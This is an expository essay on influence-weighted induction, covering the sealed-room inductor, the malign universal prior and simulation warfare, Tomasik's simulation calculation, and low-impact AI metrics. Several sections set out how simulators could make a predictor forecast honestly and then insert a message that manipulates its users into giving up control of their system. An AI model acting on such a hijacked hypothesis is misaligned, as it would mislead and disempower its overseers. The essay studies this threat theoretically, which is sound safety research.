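# Can a measure of an agent's influence separate non-simulated copies from simulated ones?

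## Copies that a predictor cannot tell apart

An influence measure assigns each copy of an agent a number for how much that copy's decision affects the world. Researchers who study induction, the theory of how to predict what comes next from past observations, took up the idea because they worried that a predictor may have many copies receiving exactly the same data, and that someone who wants to mislead it may be running most of them. If the few others affect the world more, perhaps they should count for more.

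Here, a copy is any process in the world that has the same observations and runs the same decision procedure as the agent. For example, two laptops running the same chess program on the same position hold two copies of one player. The program receives only the position, so neither copy has any information about which laptop it is on. A natural copy arose in the ordinary course of its world's history, without anyone setting it up to mislead others, while a simulated copy exists inside a computation that someone else runs.

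An agent with copies can know the whole layout of the world and still not know its own location in it. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. Suppose a clinic scans a sleeping woman, builds an exact duplicate, and wakes one of them in Oslo and the other in Lima, in identical windowless rooms. Each may know all of this and still not know which city she is in. The simplest rule gives every copy the same weight, which makes the chance of Oslo one half. If the clinic instead builds ninety-nine duplicates and wakes them all in Lima, with the original in Oslo, the same rule puts the chance of Lima at 99%, although only the number of copies there has changed.

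Theories of choice disagree about what she should do, which is a separate question from what she should believe. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by the outcomes it would cause. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcomes an agent should expect on learning that she had chosen it, whether or not the action causes them. Updateless decision theory evaluates a whole policy, meaning a plan for every possible observation, by its results across all possible worlds, and does not require the agent to work out first which copy she is.

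An inductor is a system that takes a sequence of observations and predicts what comes next. The best-known ideal inductor, due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, considers every program that could have printed the observations. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The universal prior assigns each string a probability equal to the total weight of all programs whose output begins with it. To predict the bit after 0101, an example from Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the inductor compares the probabilities of 01010 and 01011 and scales them to add up to one. If only two programs mattered, one of 10 bits that repeats 01 forever and one of 14 bits that prints 0101 and then only ones, the shorter would have 2^4 = 16 times the weight, and the next bit would be 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. The universal prior does not penalize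 programs for running time, though a variant called the speed prior does, and no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly.

Solomonoff's inductor is outside the world it predicts. Its hypotheses are programs that print the data, and they don't have to contain a machine that reads the data. In naturalized induction, the reasoner treats itself as a physical part of the world. Suppose a robot's camera shows a white wall. Solomonoff's method looks for short programs that print white pixels. A naturalized inductor looks for the places in the world where a machine of its own design has a camera pointed at something white. If there are three such machines, two in a paint shop and one in a hospital, it spreads its expectations about the next image over all three.

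### The sealed room

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from artificial intelligence, described the problem with copies in a forum post, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. MIRI (2017) listed the post as new in its March newsletter. An inductor is benign here if its predictions serve the people who consult it, and malign if they serve someone else's ends. In *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI names Taylor's post and an earlier one by the researcher Paul Christiano among the discussions that drew its attention to "subsystem alignment", the problem of parts within a system that pursue their own goals.

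In Taylor's example, humans build an inductor and feed it a string of bits, x, from a sensor. Anyone who studied x closely enough could infer that the next bits will be the answer of a person who spends a year thinking in a sealed room. That answer goes into the inductor when the year ends. At the start of the year, the humans ask the inductor to predict it, so if all goes well they get the results of a year's thought before the person has done the thinking. Taylor grants that this is probably not the best way to use an inductor, but the example makes clear that a correct prediction would be the words of that particular person in that room.

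### The anthropic update

The first difficulty concerns the universal prior and goes back to Christiano's post, *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016). Some of the programs that print x simulate a whole universe and read their output from some location in it. According to Xu, a program can predict what a person will type next by simulating the person and the immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, the universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants have reason to simulate ours. The last method may give the shortest program, despite being so roundabout, if the prior does not penalize running time.

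Xu makes this plausible with an invented programming language in which the programmer must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times in a row. Nearly any program in that language gets shorter if the programmer writes it as ordinary Python inside quotation marks and repeats letters only in the command that executes the quoted text. A universe with very simple physics, whose inhabitants simulate ours, could have the same role as that command.

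Those inhabitants would have goals, unlike a command. They could notice that their physics can be written as a very short program, conclude that people elsewhere who use a universal prior must be giving weight to their universe, and try to influence those people. They would first have to work out which places in their universe a short program is likely to read. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple local rule, Xu suggests the cells near the starting pattern. Then they would work out who consults a universal prior before an important decision, and what data that person feeds into it. They would write exactly those data in the chosen places, to keep their universe among the hypotheses that fit. When the decision came, they would write something else. In the sealed-room case, they would reproduce x and then replace the person's answer with one of their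 own.

The anthropic update is the step in which the inhabitants ask who uses the prior, and on what. They condition on the fact that somebody is feeding this string into an inductor with this particular prior. Solomonoff induction cannot do the same, because nothing in it represents the fact that somebody consults it. It starts from all strings that programs print, most of which nobody will ever feed into anything. A hypothesis that describes the humans' world directly needs extra bits to pick out the one sensor whose readings count. The hypothesis that contains the inhabitants doesn't need many of those bits, since the inhabitants work out much of that selection themselves.

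Xu roughly estimates the advantage. Suppose that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours a given civilization, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to bother with. A civilization that ignores every other case can then concentrate its predictions by a factor of between a billion and a trillion. This is worth 30 to 40 bits, since each bit doubles or halves the weight in the prior. Xu also estimates the length of the hypothesis. About 16 bytes might be enough to specify the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading the output, and Xu allows 10 to 1000 bytes for such universes in general. Specifying the observations that single out an important decision made with this prior would take something like a million bytes. These figures are guesses. The 8 bytes for the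 starting pattern are based only on the known sizes of small patterns that grow without limit or replicate themselves, which are far simpler than a civilization. But the gap between a thousand bytes and a million leaves room for large errors.

Taylor adds that a convolutional neural network large enough to simulate the Game of Life would have the same weakness as Solomonoff's construction.

### Simulation warfare

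If the harm comes from the inductor's failure to account for its own situation, a natural fix is to make it do so. Taylor considers a naturalized variant of Solomonoff induction that would make the anthropic update itself, but treats it as not yet invented (infra-Bayesian physicalism is one later attempt). A commenter on the post proposes an indirect fix, which is to let hypotheses include the agent's own source code while adding almost nothing to their length. "The place in spacetime where this code is running" then becomes a short description, which reduces the true hypothesis's initial disadvantage against the malicious ones.

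This fix exposes the inductor to a cruder attack, which Taylor calls simulation warfare. A naturalized inductor that has received x looks for all the inductors like itself that have received x, and bases its prediction on what they receive next. Suppose alien civilizations use some of their resources to guess plausible values of x. For each guess, they build naturalized inductors and feed them the guessed x, followed by a continuation y chosen for its effect, such as a message that would manipulate the humans into giving up control of their system. If a guess is right, these inductors are copies of the humans' inductor, with the same input up to the last bit of x, so further thought about x cannot distinguish them from it.

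Equal weight settles what happens next. Write n for the number of natural copies, which go on to receive the person's real answer, and N for the number of planted copies, which go on to receive y. Then

P(y | x) = N / (N + n).

With one natural copy and a thousand planted ones, the inductor gives the aliens' message a probability of 99.9%. If several civilizations compete, each gets a share of the probability proportional to the number of machines it has built. These probabilities don't depend on how well the inductor reasons or how much the humans know about the person in the room. Only the difficulty of guessing x limits the attackers. A civilization whose guesses match one time in a million has to build a million machines for every copy it gains, so a long and peculiar x gives the humans some protection. The argument works only if, as Taylor supposes, the aliens guess well.

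The prediction is correct in one sense, because most inductors that have received x do receive y next. Another comment under the post makes the same point from a first-person view. If someone thinks it likely that aliens have made copies of him, all about to see something quite different within the hour, it is entirely rational for him to seriously consider that he may not be on Earth. But the humans wanted to know what their colleague would say, and weighting all copies equally gives a prediction of what usually follows x across the universe instead.

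### Zoo planets

Simulations might not count if a computer leaves some trace in the world it simulates, or if a good theory of physical reality assigns no weight to events inside a computation. Taylor accepts that there may plausibly be some way to tell that the aliens' simulations are "not real", and then describes a version of the scenario without them. A sufficiently advanced civilization could use some of the universe's many galaxies to build planets like those on which life evolves naturally. On each of these zoo planets, a person of flesh and blood sits in a real sealed room, next to a real inductor. Hidden microscopic machines, called nanobots, influence what the person says when the year is over.

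A copy on such a planet is a zoo copy. It and its surroundings are made of ordinary matter, as the natural copy and its surroundings are. Any test for being in a simulation, whether it looks for glitches, missing detail or the underlying hardware, gives the correct result that a zoo planet is not a simulation, but this makes the humans there no safer. Planets take more resources than computers, so the aliens will have fewer zoo copies than they could have had simulated ones. But N only has to exceed n, so a modest number of zoos is enough if natural Earths with exactly this x are rare.

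A natural copy and a zoo copy still differ in their past, because somebody arranged the zoo, and in their future, because a decision on a natural Earth may have much wider effects. Neither difference shows up in the bits in x. Taylor suggests using the difference in effects by weighting each copy in proportion to its influence.

### Whether anyone could capture the universal prior

Simulation warfare requires aliens with spare resources, a good guess at x, and a rule of equal weight. The attack on the universal prior requires much more, and critics have questioned nearly every part of it.

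Xu argues that a program which predicts well for a million bits and then turns malign needs no extra length for the turn, so an honest program need not win by being shorter. The malign program specifies a universe, and the inhabitants decide for themselves to be accurate first and deceptive later. Rival civilizations would not necessarily cancel one another out. Weight falls exponentially with program length, so a single simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior. A hundred equal rivals could also each act with a probability of 1% and expect a hundredth of the gains, at a penalty of about 7 bits each.

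It is harder to explain how the inhabitants would find the right place to write. Their physics may reveal nothing about which part of their universe the program reads, in which case intelligence and effort would not help them guess. Xu credits Christiano with the reply that the honest hypotheses have the same problem, since a program that reads the signal from one camera on Earth, starting at one particular moment, also uses a complicated rule. A civilization can also write in many conspicuous places at once and skip those it cannot control, while the camera is wherever somebody happened to put it. How the two kinds of hypothesis compare depends on how short reading rules are distributed over universes, which nobody has calculated.

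Cole Wyeth was at first sceptical of the malign prior argument. He reasoned that if the universal prior assigns serious weight to being in a simulation, then so should we, and there is no real attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* withdraws part of this. Anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it, but Solomonoff induction has no built-in preference for hypotheses in which the predictor is physical. It therefore treats it as a remarkable coincidence that the data come from a sensor on a robot and not from the inside of a star. The hypothesis of a universe whose inhabitants single out decision-makers explains this coincidence, and so gains weight it does not deserve.

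Wyeth calls the universe where someone uses the prior Predictoria and the attackers' universe Adversaria, and he quotes an argument by Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory, that brings the counting of copies back in. Let both universes have the same laws of physics, P, and let K stand for the length of the shortest description of a thing. The program for the real planet then has the length

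K(P) + K(starting conditions of Predictoria, given P) + K(pointer to the planet),

and the program for one of Adversaria's reconstructions has the length

K(P) + K(starting conditions of Adversaria, given P) + K(pointer to the reconstruction).

The second sum does not include the machinery of deception, because that machinery evolves from the starting conditions. If the two lengths are about equal, each reconstruction has roughly the same weight as the original, so a trillion reconstructions together have about a trillion times its weight. Dai imagines full-scale physical reconstructions with hidden nanobots, so these are also zoo copies. He also has to assume that civilizations at Predictoria's stage fairly often go on to behave like Adversaria's.

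Under the universal prior, additional copies help the attackers only until almost any short pointer into Adversaria lands on one. All the reconstructions together can never weigh more than Adversaria weighs without a pointer. Telling a trillion places apart takes pointers of about 40 bits, since 2^40 is roughly a trillion, so Dai's equality requires the pointer to the real planet to be long too, as it may be in a large universe. If every copy instead has equal weight, the attackers' odds keep rising with each copy they build.

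Wyeth reduces the dispute to whether a description of Adversaria's laws of physics is longer than a pointer to one particular planet and predictor in Predictoria. He cannot say which is longer, though he concedes that the attackers have an advantage because they would care only about planets with decision-makers on them. He thinks Predictoria should still eventually learn that it is not in a simulation where somebody intervenes, because a theory of such a simulation has to specify the moment of intervention, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. Dai had argued that the simulators can stop a run once the intervention is over and reuse the computing power for a new run with an untouched history, which keeps up the number of simulations however long Predictoria waits. Wyeth still regards the long run as settled, but he allows that it may be very long, and that fear of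 Adversaria might influence decisions for many years, especially around important moments.

Wyeth's remaining reservations are about how many conditions the attack requires. Adversaria must be simple and must evolve intelligent life early, since a pointer to a very late time takes more bits. Its inhabitants must care a lot about what happens in other universes and have a lot of computing power to spare for the attack. They may also have to coordinate with other attackers they can reason about only imperfectly. Wyeth finds no clear logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

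Computability raises a different kind of doubt, because nobody inside a computable universe can run the universal prior or simulate somebody who does. The attackers must therefore study a computable substitute, and any useful substitute is likely to give more weight to programs that finish quickly, which a program that simulates whole galaxies to reach one sensor does not. So the attackers can influence the universal prior but cannot reason about it well enough, and they cannot influence the practical substitutes that they can reason about. One reply is that predicting a procedure does not require running it. An expert who advises a government alongside nine others, for example, can make a fair guess at how the officials will decide whom to trust. The attackers' case differs because it involves a loop. The prior contains civilizations that model the prior, which contains civilizations that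 model it in turn, each more coarsely than the last, and a small error at one level may grow across the others. Without a formal model of this loop, neither side can show that its intuition holds.

The attackers, moreover, are also trying to work out which program they live in. By planting false data, they help make the full set of universes one in which beings like them get deceived, and it is not obvious why they would spend resources on that. The argument works only if someone is more gullible than the attackers. In the sealed-room story, the humans fill that role by assumption, because they consult the inductor and act on its output.

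Solomonoff's method guarantees that its expected prediction error, added up over all the data it will ever receive, stays below a bound set by the length of the shortest program that predicts the data correctly. A commenter under Wyeth's post finds reassurance in a version of this result for inductors with limits on program length and running time. Another replies that the bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. If a hypothesis contains inhabitants with goals, they can have it predict correctly for as long as they like and make their one error on the decision that matters to them. That error would hardly matter to an inductor that forecasts tomorrow's weather every day, but the sealed room involves only one decision.

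A third commenter blames decision theory rather than the prior. Simulators will copy an agent only if they expect to sway it, so an agent with a policy of refusing to do what they want removes their reason to simulate it. On this view, agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory are vulnerable. The objection is that an agent needs some picture of its situation before it can apply any policy, and that picture comes from the prior. An agent that holds a malign hypothesis takes it to be an accurate description of the world, so it has no reason to see the simulators as adversaries. The remedy is even harder to apply in Taylor's example, because the inductor only makes predictions. The humans who read its output would have to adopt the policy, and they would need to know which predictions to reject.

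## Weighting copies by influence instead of counting them

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor tentatively suggests giving a copy more weight if its predictions guide decisions with effects across much of the universe. The suggestion relies on a difference in influence between any one natural Earth and any one zoo planet. The people on a natural Earth may one day decide what happens to a large region of space, while those on a zoo planet live inside someone else's territory, and their keepers have little reason to let them make such decisions. A planted copy would therefore still count, but for less. This approach depends on how influence is measured, and Taylor is pessimistic about getting the measure right.

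Write I_i for the influence of copy i, and m for the number of copies. The weight of copy i is

w_i = I_i / (I_1 + I_2 + … + I_m).

The weights are proportional to influence and add up to one. If all m copies have the same influence, each gets a weight of 1/m, as under the equal-weight rule.

### From weights to a prediction

Weights can change an inductor's output only if it has a score to optimize. A common score is log loss, which is −log of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. This penalty is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Ordinary training counts every case equally, while influence-weighted training multiplies each copy's penalty by its weight w_i.

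All the copies have received the same x and run the same procedure, so they all output the same probabilities q. If copy i goes on to receive b_i, the weighted loss is

loss(q) = −Σ_i w_i log q(b_i).

Let W(b) be the total weight of the copies that receive b. Grouping the copies by what they receive gives

loss(q) = −Σ_b W(b) log q(b).

The best q is the one that no small shift of probability can improve. With natural logarithms, raising q(b) by a tiny amount ε lowers the loss by about ε·W(b)/q(b), and the same amount has to come off some other continuation. At the minimum, therefore, the ratio W(b)/q(b) is the same for every b. Both W and q add up to one, so the ratio is one, and

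q(b) = W(b) = (total influence of the copies that see b) / (total influence of all copies).

If two copies have influence 3 and 1, and the first is about to receive a 1 and the second a 0, the inductor should give the 1 a probability of 75%, for a weighted average loss of 0.81 bits. The loss would be 1 bit for a forecast of 50% and 0.94 bits for an overconfident 90%. If all copies have equal influence, the formula gives N / (N + n) for the aliens' message, as before.

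### One copy against a billion

Suppose that one natural copy has an influence of 1,000,000 and a billion simulated copies have an influence of 0.000001 each. Counting copies gives the natural copy a weight of about one in a billion. But the simulated copies have a combined influence of 1,000, so weighting by influence gives the natural copy 1,000,000 / 1,001,000, or about 99.9%. If each simulated copy instead has an influence of 0.01, their total is 10,000,000 and the natural copy's share falls to about 9%. At 0.001 each, the simulated copies together have as much influence as the natural one.

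Taylor compares one natural Earth with one zoo Earth, but the prediction depends on the total influence of each kind. The attackers' copies outnumber the natural ones by a billion to one, so the natural copies outweigh them only if each has more than a billion times the influence of a simulated copy. The attackers can also make up for lower influence by building more copies. If each simulated copy has an influence of 0.000001, the attackers break even with a trillion copies instead of a billion.

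In the 99.9% case, the inductor predicts the person's real answer. One copy goes on to receive that answer and a billion receive something else. The prediction is about as bad as possible for a typical copy, but it is good where the decision matters. Similarly, if a weather service could issue only one forecast for a whole country, and a single valley grew nearly all the wheat, the forecast that protected the harvest would describe the weather in that valley, even if it was wrong for most of the population.

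A person who knew the whole layout could reach the same decision without reweighting. Under equal weight, the natural copy has a probability of about one in a billion and a million units at stake, while the simulated copies have nearly all the probability and a millionth of a unit at stake. Multiplying probability by stakes favours the natural copy by 1000 to 1, the same odds that weighting gives. A commenter under Taylor's post similarly argues that someone whose self on Earth has a much better chance of a large impact than his other copies should behave as if he were on Earth, whatever he believes about where he is. But in the sealed-room story, the humans receive only a prediction, with no list of copies and stakes, so the inductor has to do the weighting. The humans must not then multiply by the stakes again, because the 99.9% already includes them and a second multiplication would turn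 odds of a thousand to one into a million billion to one.

Ignoring the simulated copies altogether is a more drastic rule. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, quotes a remark by Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, that a man who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental hospital, because his actions matter a lot if he is right. This gives no weight to the patients, who stand for the simulated copies. But a patient can be kind or cruel to others on the ward, and with enough patients, the combined effects might outweigh those of a single emperor.

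### Many small effects against one large one

Brian Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, tried to estimate which side of that comparison is larger. He was writing about altruism, and the simulators he considered are future civilizations that model planets like ours with no particular wish to deceive anyone's inductor. He wanted to test what he calls far-future fanaticism, the view that our effects on the next billions of years matter so much that helping anyone alive today is negligible by comparison. Most simulations will probably end early, because a civilization can run many short ones with the computing power needed for one long one, so working for the far future achieves something only on a real planet. Helping in the short term achieves something in every copy of the world that contains the creatures being helped.

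Tomasik measures everything in years of experience, with one year of a typical human's life as the unit. The calculation takes five quantities, and it is easiest to follow with one real planet per civilization (his letter N becomes H here, since N already stands for planted copies):

- E is the experience on a planet in the near term, say the next century or two.
- H is the experience that an average civilization creates later, mostly inside computers.
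- F is the fraction of H that goes into detailed simulations of planets about to colonize space.
- T is how much more it matters to influence a year of far-future experience than a year of present experience, because future minds may feel more intensely and be easier to affect.
- D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future at all.

For each real planet there are then F·H/E simulated ones. If all copies of a person make the same choice, work for the far future is worth L = H·T·D, since it pays off only on the real planet. Short-term work is worth S = E·(1 + F·H/E), since it pays off on all of them. The ratio is

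L/S = T·D / (E/H + F).

This version of the calculation draws on anthropic decision theory. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) uses that theory to find the right decision in self-locating problems without first calculating the probabilities of being one copy or another. Tomasik also uses the older method, in which a person thinks he is a single copy drawn at random, and gets the same ratio. His small example has one real Earth and three simulated ones, and the average future is 6.5 times as large as E. The chance of being on the real Earth is a quarter, and L/S is 6.5/4, or about 1.6, times T·D.

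If the future is very large, E/H is close to zero and the ratio is approximately T·D/F. This approximation doesn't depend on the size of the future, because a bigger future increases how much the natural copy can influence and how many simulated copies the future can support in the same proportion.

Something similar happens in Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and claims power over the lives of an enormous number of people. If the number is large enough, paying seems worthwhile however unlikely the story is. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability of having power over that many people should fall as their number rises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called this a leverage penalty and observed that people in a vast population cannot all have sole control over one another's existence. On Tomasik's reading, for every person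 who meets an honest mugger with power over K people, a number of others proportional to K face liars, pranks or hallucinations. The chance of helping K people is then about k/K for some constant k, so the expected number helped stays near k however large K gets. Influence weighting multiplies by the same factor that the penalty divides by, so a larger claim of influence does not by itself strengthen the case for paying.

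Tomasik then fills in the numbers. He sets D at one in a thousand. One factor of ten comes from uncertainty about whether an action will help or harm: he can imagine being 75% confident about a short-term effect on wild animals, but more like 53% about many far-future questions. A further factor of a hundred comes from later generations, who may overrule whatever people decide today. He sets T at 10,000, which would be right even if only 0.01% of future experience were a hundred million times as intense as ours. For F he takes one in a million. He assumes that one part in ten thousand of future experience goes into simulations of ancestors, and that one in a hundred of those covers the period just before a civilization expands into space. The result is

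L/S ≈ 10^4 × 10^(−3) / 10^(−6) = 10^7.

Work for the far future still comes out about ten million times as valuable. Without any simulations, F would be zero, and the same T and D would give a ratio of at least 10^31 if E/H is below 10^(−30), as Tomasik suggests it may be. Counting the simulated copies lowers that ratio by about 24 orders of magnitude, but the natural copies still outweigh them.

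Tomasik's ratio also fits the formula for weights if each copy's influence is the most it can achieve, which is H·T·D on a real planet and E in a simulation. An influence-weighted inductor would then give odds of T·D/F to being on a real planet. With Tomasik's figures, the simulated copies would together get about one ten-millionth of the total weight. But this requires choosing one number per copy, which Tomasik does not do. A simulated copy contributes nothing to L and as much as any other copy to S, so how much it matters depends on the action being considered.

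He stresses that all of these inputs are guesses, and he deliberately set them higher than his median estimates because extreme cases dominate an expected value. The conclusion depends most on T and D. Because F is a fraction and cannot exceed one, the ratio cannot fall below about ten when T·D is ten. But if future experience is no more intense than ours, T·D is one in a thousand, and short-term work matters more once F exceeds that. An earlier version of the calculation, in a forum comment, used an intensity of 100, a discount of one in a million and a simulated fraction of one in ten thousand, which give a ratio of exactly one.

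One commenter thinks Tomasik's F is far too high, because if the future is 10^30 times as valuable as this century, most simulations would presumably cover later periods too, and hardly any would cover ours. A smaller F favours the natural copies even more. But Tomasik expects a few long simulations and very many short ones, like the processes on an ordinary computer. He also thinks simulators would find the years before expansion into space especially interesting.

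Tomasik's argument doesn't need near-certainty that simulations exist. If there is only a 1% chance that they are common, the expected value of short-term work falls by at most a factor of about a hundred, and 10^7 becomes 10^9. A person who thinks of himself as just one copy could object that he may be on a real planet, where the stakes are astronomical, and can ignore the rest. Tomasik replies that the person's choice also determines what all his simulated copies do, and there may be astronomically many of them.

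Simulations also differ in how much they simulate in detail. A solipsist simulation has one detailed mind in an otherwise superficial world. A civilization could run about seven billion of these with the computing power needed to simulate a full human population, but the person in each one would have nobody else to help. The total impact of each kind of simulation is the number of copies times the impact of each copy, and Tomasik thinks it is not obvious whether this total is highest for one mind, a full planet, or something in between. He also suspects that powerful people have more simulated copies than ordinary people, because they are more useful to study and more entertaining to watch. This would work against influence weighting, because the most influential natural copies would also have the most simulated copies to outweigh.

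For the sealed room, the weakest step is Tomasik's assumption, made to simplify the algebra, that civilizations simulate each kind of planet in proportion to how common it is. Under that assumption, the computing power of all the futures that real planets lead to limits how many simulated copies any one Earth can have. Tomasik's estimate of ten million to one is for an average planet, and he allows for an exception if ours is an extremely popular target. Attackers who want to mislead one particular inductor would make our planet such a target by copying a single Earth with a single x far more often than its share.

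Estimates of the balance can change considerably even without attackers. In 2010, one forum writer was inclined to act mostly as if the unsimulated copy were the only one. Fifteen years later, the writer considered influence through simulated copies about equally important. Part of the reason was that simulated copies could be very numerous, since there may be universes with vastly more computing power than ours and many motives for running simulations besides an interest in ancestors. The writer had also become more pessimistic about how well our civilization would handle the arrival of advanced AI, which lowers the value of trying to influence the unsimulated world.

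### Weighting whole worlds

The same method can weight possible worlds instead of copies within one world. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* studies civilizations that expand at close to the speed of light and visibly change the regions they control. Its measure of decision-worthiness multiplies a world's prior probability by the expected number of one's copies there whose civilizations go on to expand. For a person who cares about total welfare, it also multiplies by the resources those civilizations will control. The product is how heavily the person should bet on being in that world when making decisions.

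A later forum post on how common space-faring civilizations are derives a similar quantity, called decision-relevance, from the value of an action. It treats choosing an action A as evidence about which world W is real. If U(W) is the value of a world, the gain from A is

Σ_W [P(W | A) − P(W)]·U(W) = Σ_W [P(A | W)/P(A) − 1]·P(W)·U(W),

where the second form follows from Bayes' theorem. Only the bracket involves the action. The size of P(W)·U(W) therefore measures how much a world matters before anyone knows which actions are available. A terrible world can matter as much as a wonderful one, so the post ignores the sign. The shifts in probability add up to zero, which makes it possible to subtract the average value of all worlds from U(W) without changing the gain. What remains is the difference between a world and the average, and a world that is exactly average has no relevance.

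The post then splits the relevance of a world into its probability, the relative value of the part that the agent affects directly, and a multiplier for other agents whose choices correlate with the agent's. Under causal decision theory, these other agents add nothing. Including them can change which world gets more weight. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a crowded universe in which our descendants get 1% of the resources, and a 10% chance of an empty one in which they get everything. Ignoring copies, and using resources as a stand-in for value, the two worlds score 0.009 and 0.1, so the empty universe gets about 92% of the weight. If the crowded universe also contains 49 other civilizations with exact copies of us, each getting 1% of the resources, its score rises to 0.45 and it gets about 82% of the weight.

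If only our own descendants count, the worlds that matter most in the post's comparison are those where our civilization is alone in the region it can reach. If the descendants of exact copies count too, a world's relevance at first rises with the number of civilizations, because more civilizations means more copies. It falls once there is more than about one civilization per reachable region, because exact copies of us must also see a sky without aliens, and such skies become rare in a crowded universe.

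These weights guide which world to plan for. The probability P(W) stays in the formula as a separate factor, whereas Taylor's inductor would output a single number that already includes influence. A commenter on the grabby aliens report suggests a rule closer to Taylor's. The self-indication assumption, a principle of self-locating belief, favours worlds in proportion to how many observers like oneself they contain. The commenter's variant would instead favour worlds according to how likely they are to produce a path from such an observer to consequences the observer cares about.

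## Formal definitions of an agent's influence, tested on two copies

Influence weighting needs a number for every copy. The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order, because many copies with little influence can together outweigh one with a lot. Taylor's post, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, gives no formula for them. Researchers in other fields have formally defined influence to limit an AI's side effects, motivate robots or study the pursuit of power. They were not trying to tell copies apart, so applying their definitions to copies is a new use.

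A simple test case has one natural copy and one zoo copy that have received the same x. Each can print message A or message B. On both planets, A leads to a public holiday the next day and B to an ordinary working day. On the natural Earth, A also leads people to settle a million star systems that would stay empty after B. On the zoo Earth, the keepers rebuild the planet after that day, whichever message the copy printed. A measure that suits Taylor's purpose should give the natural copy a far larger number.

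### What any definition needs

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews attempts to design AI systems that change little in the world. It divides the problem of measuring impact into choosing a baseline, measuring the difference from it, and predicting what an action will do. A measure of copies' influence also needs a way to find the copies in a model of the world.

Suppose an agent considers five possible worlds, each with a prior probability of one fifth, and makes some observation. Two of the worlds contain no agents, and a third contains agents but none that makes this observation. The other two each contain exactly one agent that makes it, so each has a posterior probability of one half. If the agent that makes the observation presses a button in only one of these two worlds, evidential decision theory recommends pressing the button whenever that world is the better one.

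This calculation is easy only because the description specifies where the agents are. A physical model, such as a cellular automaton, lists the states of cells or particles. An observation is a string of data, and nothing in the physics determines which particles make up an agent reading that string. Rob Bensinger calls the task of connecting the physical model to the observation "building phenomenological bridges". The task is trivial for a world that contains only rocks, but in general there may be no objective fact about whether a physical process runs a particular algorithm.

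The choice of bridge can reverse a decision. Two similar agents with the same goals sit in separate rooms, each with a button. The first agent's button adds 1 unit of value and the second agent's button removes 50. An agent that follows causal decision theory and identifies itself only with the first will press, expecting to gain 1. If it thinks it is equally likely to be either agent, pressing has an expected value of (1 − 50)/2 = −24.5, so it should not press.

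Counting a process as an instance of the agent whenever their outputs match ignores differences in how they produce those outputs. Merge sort and insertion sort, two methods of putting a list in order, give the same result for every list but go through quite different steps. Partial matches are harder still to handle, because one number can't capture the pattern of probabilities that makes up the dependence between two processes. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism, the subject of AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), also deals with how to link an agent to the processes that count as instances of it.

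The test case avoids this problem by stating where the two copies are, but it still needs a counterfactual in which a copy acts differently. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of other variables and random noise. An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the function for A with the fixed value a and leaves the other functions unchanged. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance and, through attendance, the students' test results, but not how many students are ill.

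If two copies run the same procedure on the same input, intervening on only one of them describes something that cannot happen. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that include themselves in the universes they model and treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. The more common approach keeps the agent's policy outside the model. The test case follows this approach and credits each copy only with the effects on its own planet.

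The baseline is also a matter of choice. Naiff and Goel point out that doing nothing, which seems the obvious baseline, would make a self-driving car crash in a bend. For the inductor in the sealed-room story, doing nothing might mean printing no prediction. The humans would then hear the person's real answer after a year, so a correct prediction only gives them the answer a year sooner. If the baseline is instead printing the aliens' message, the same prediction decides who controls the humans' system. In the test case, the alternative to A is always B.

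### Distance between two futures

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes penalizing an AI for changing the world, so that it does little harm even when given a careless goal such as making paperclips. The paper compares the world in which the AI receives a signal that switches it on (X) with the world in which something blocks the signal and the AI stays off (¬X).

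Their main difficulty is that everything has some effect, and small physical disturbances spread quickly. *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023) repeats a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, in which the gravitational effect of one uncertain flap of a butterfly's wing in the Andromeda galaxy makes the direction of an air molecule on Earth completely uncertain after about 30 collisions. The uncertain position of a single electron at the edge of the visible universe has the same effect after about 50. *Indeterminism and classical mechanics* (2026) finds that after about 25 collisions, a tiny uncertainty can change which molecule is hit. Air molecules collide billions of times a second, so the particles around either copy will soon be in different places after A than after B. A distance that adds up these displacements therefore grows for both copies.

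How fast such disturbances reach the weather is less certain. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so halving a forecast model's grid spacing does not double how far ahead it can predict, according to Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. *The real butterfly effect* reports that the phenomenon is intermittent in the atmosphere, and that whether the standard equations of fluid flow produce it is still an open question. But over long periods, a small change can have lasting effects in other ways. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger now indirectly delays a conception by seconds, so a different person is born.

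Armstrong and Levinstein therefore ignore most physical detail. They describe each world w by a long list of variables, V_w, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these variables agree. One version of their penalty is

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|,

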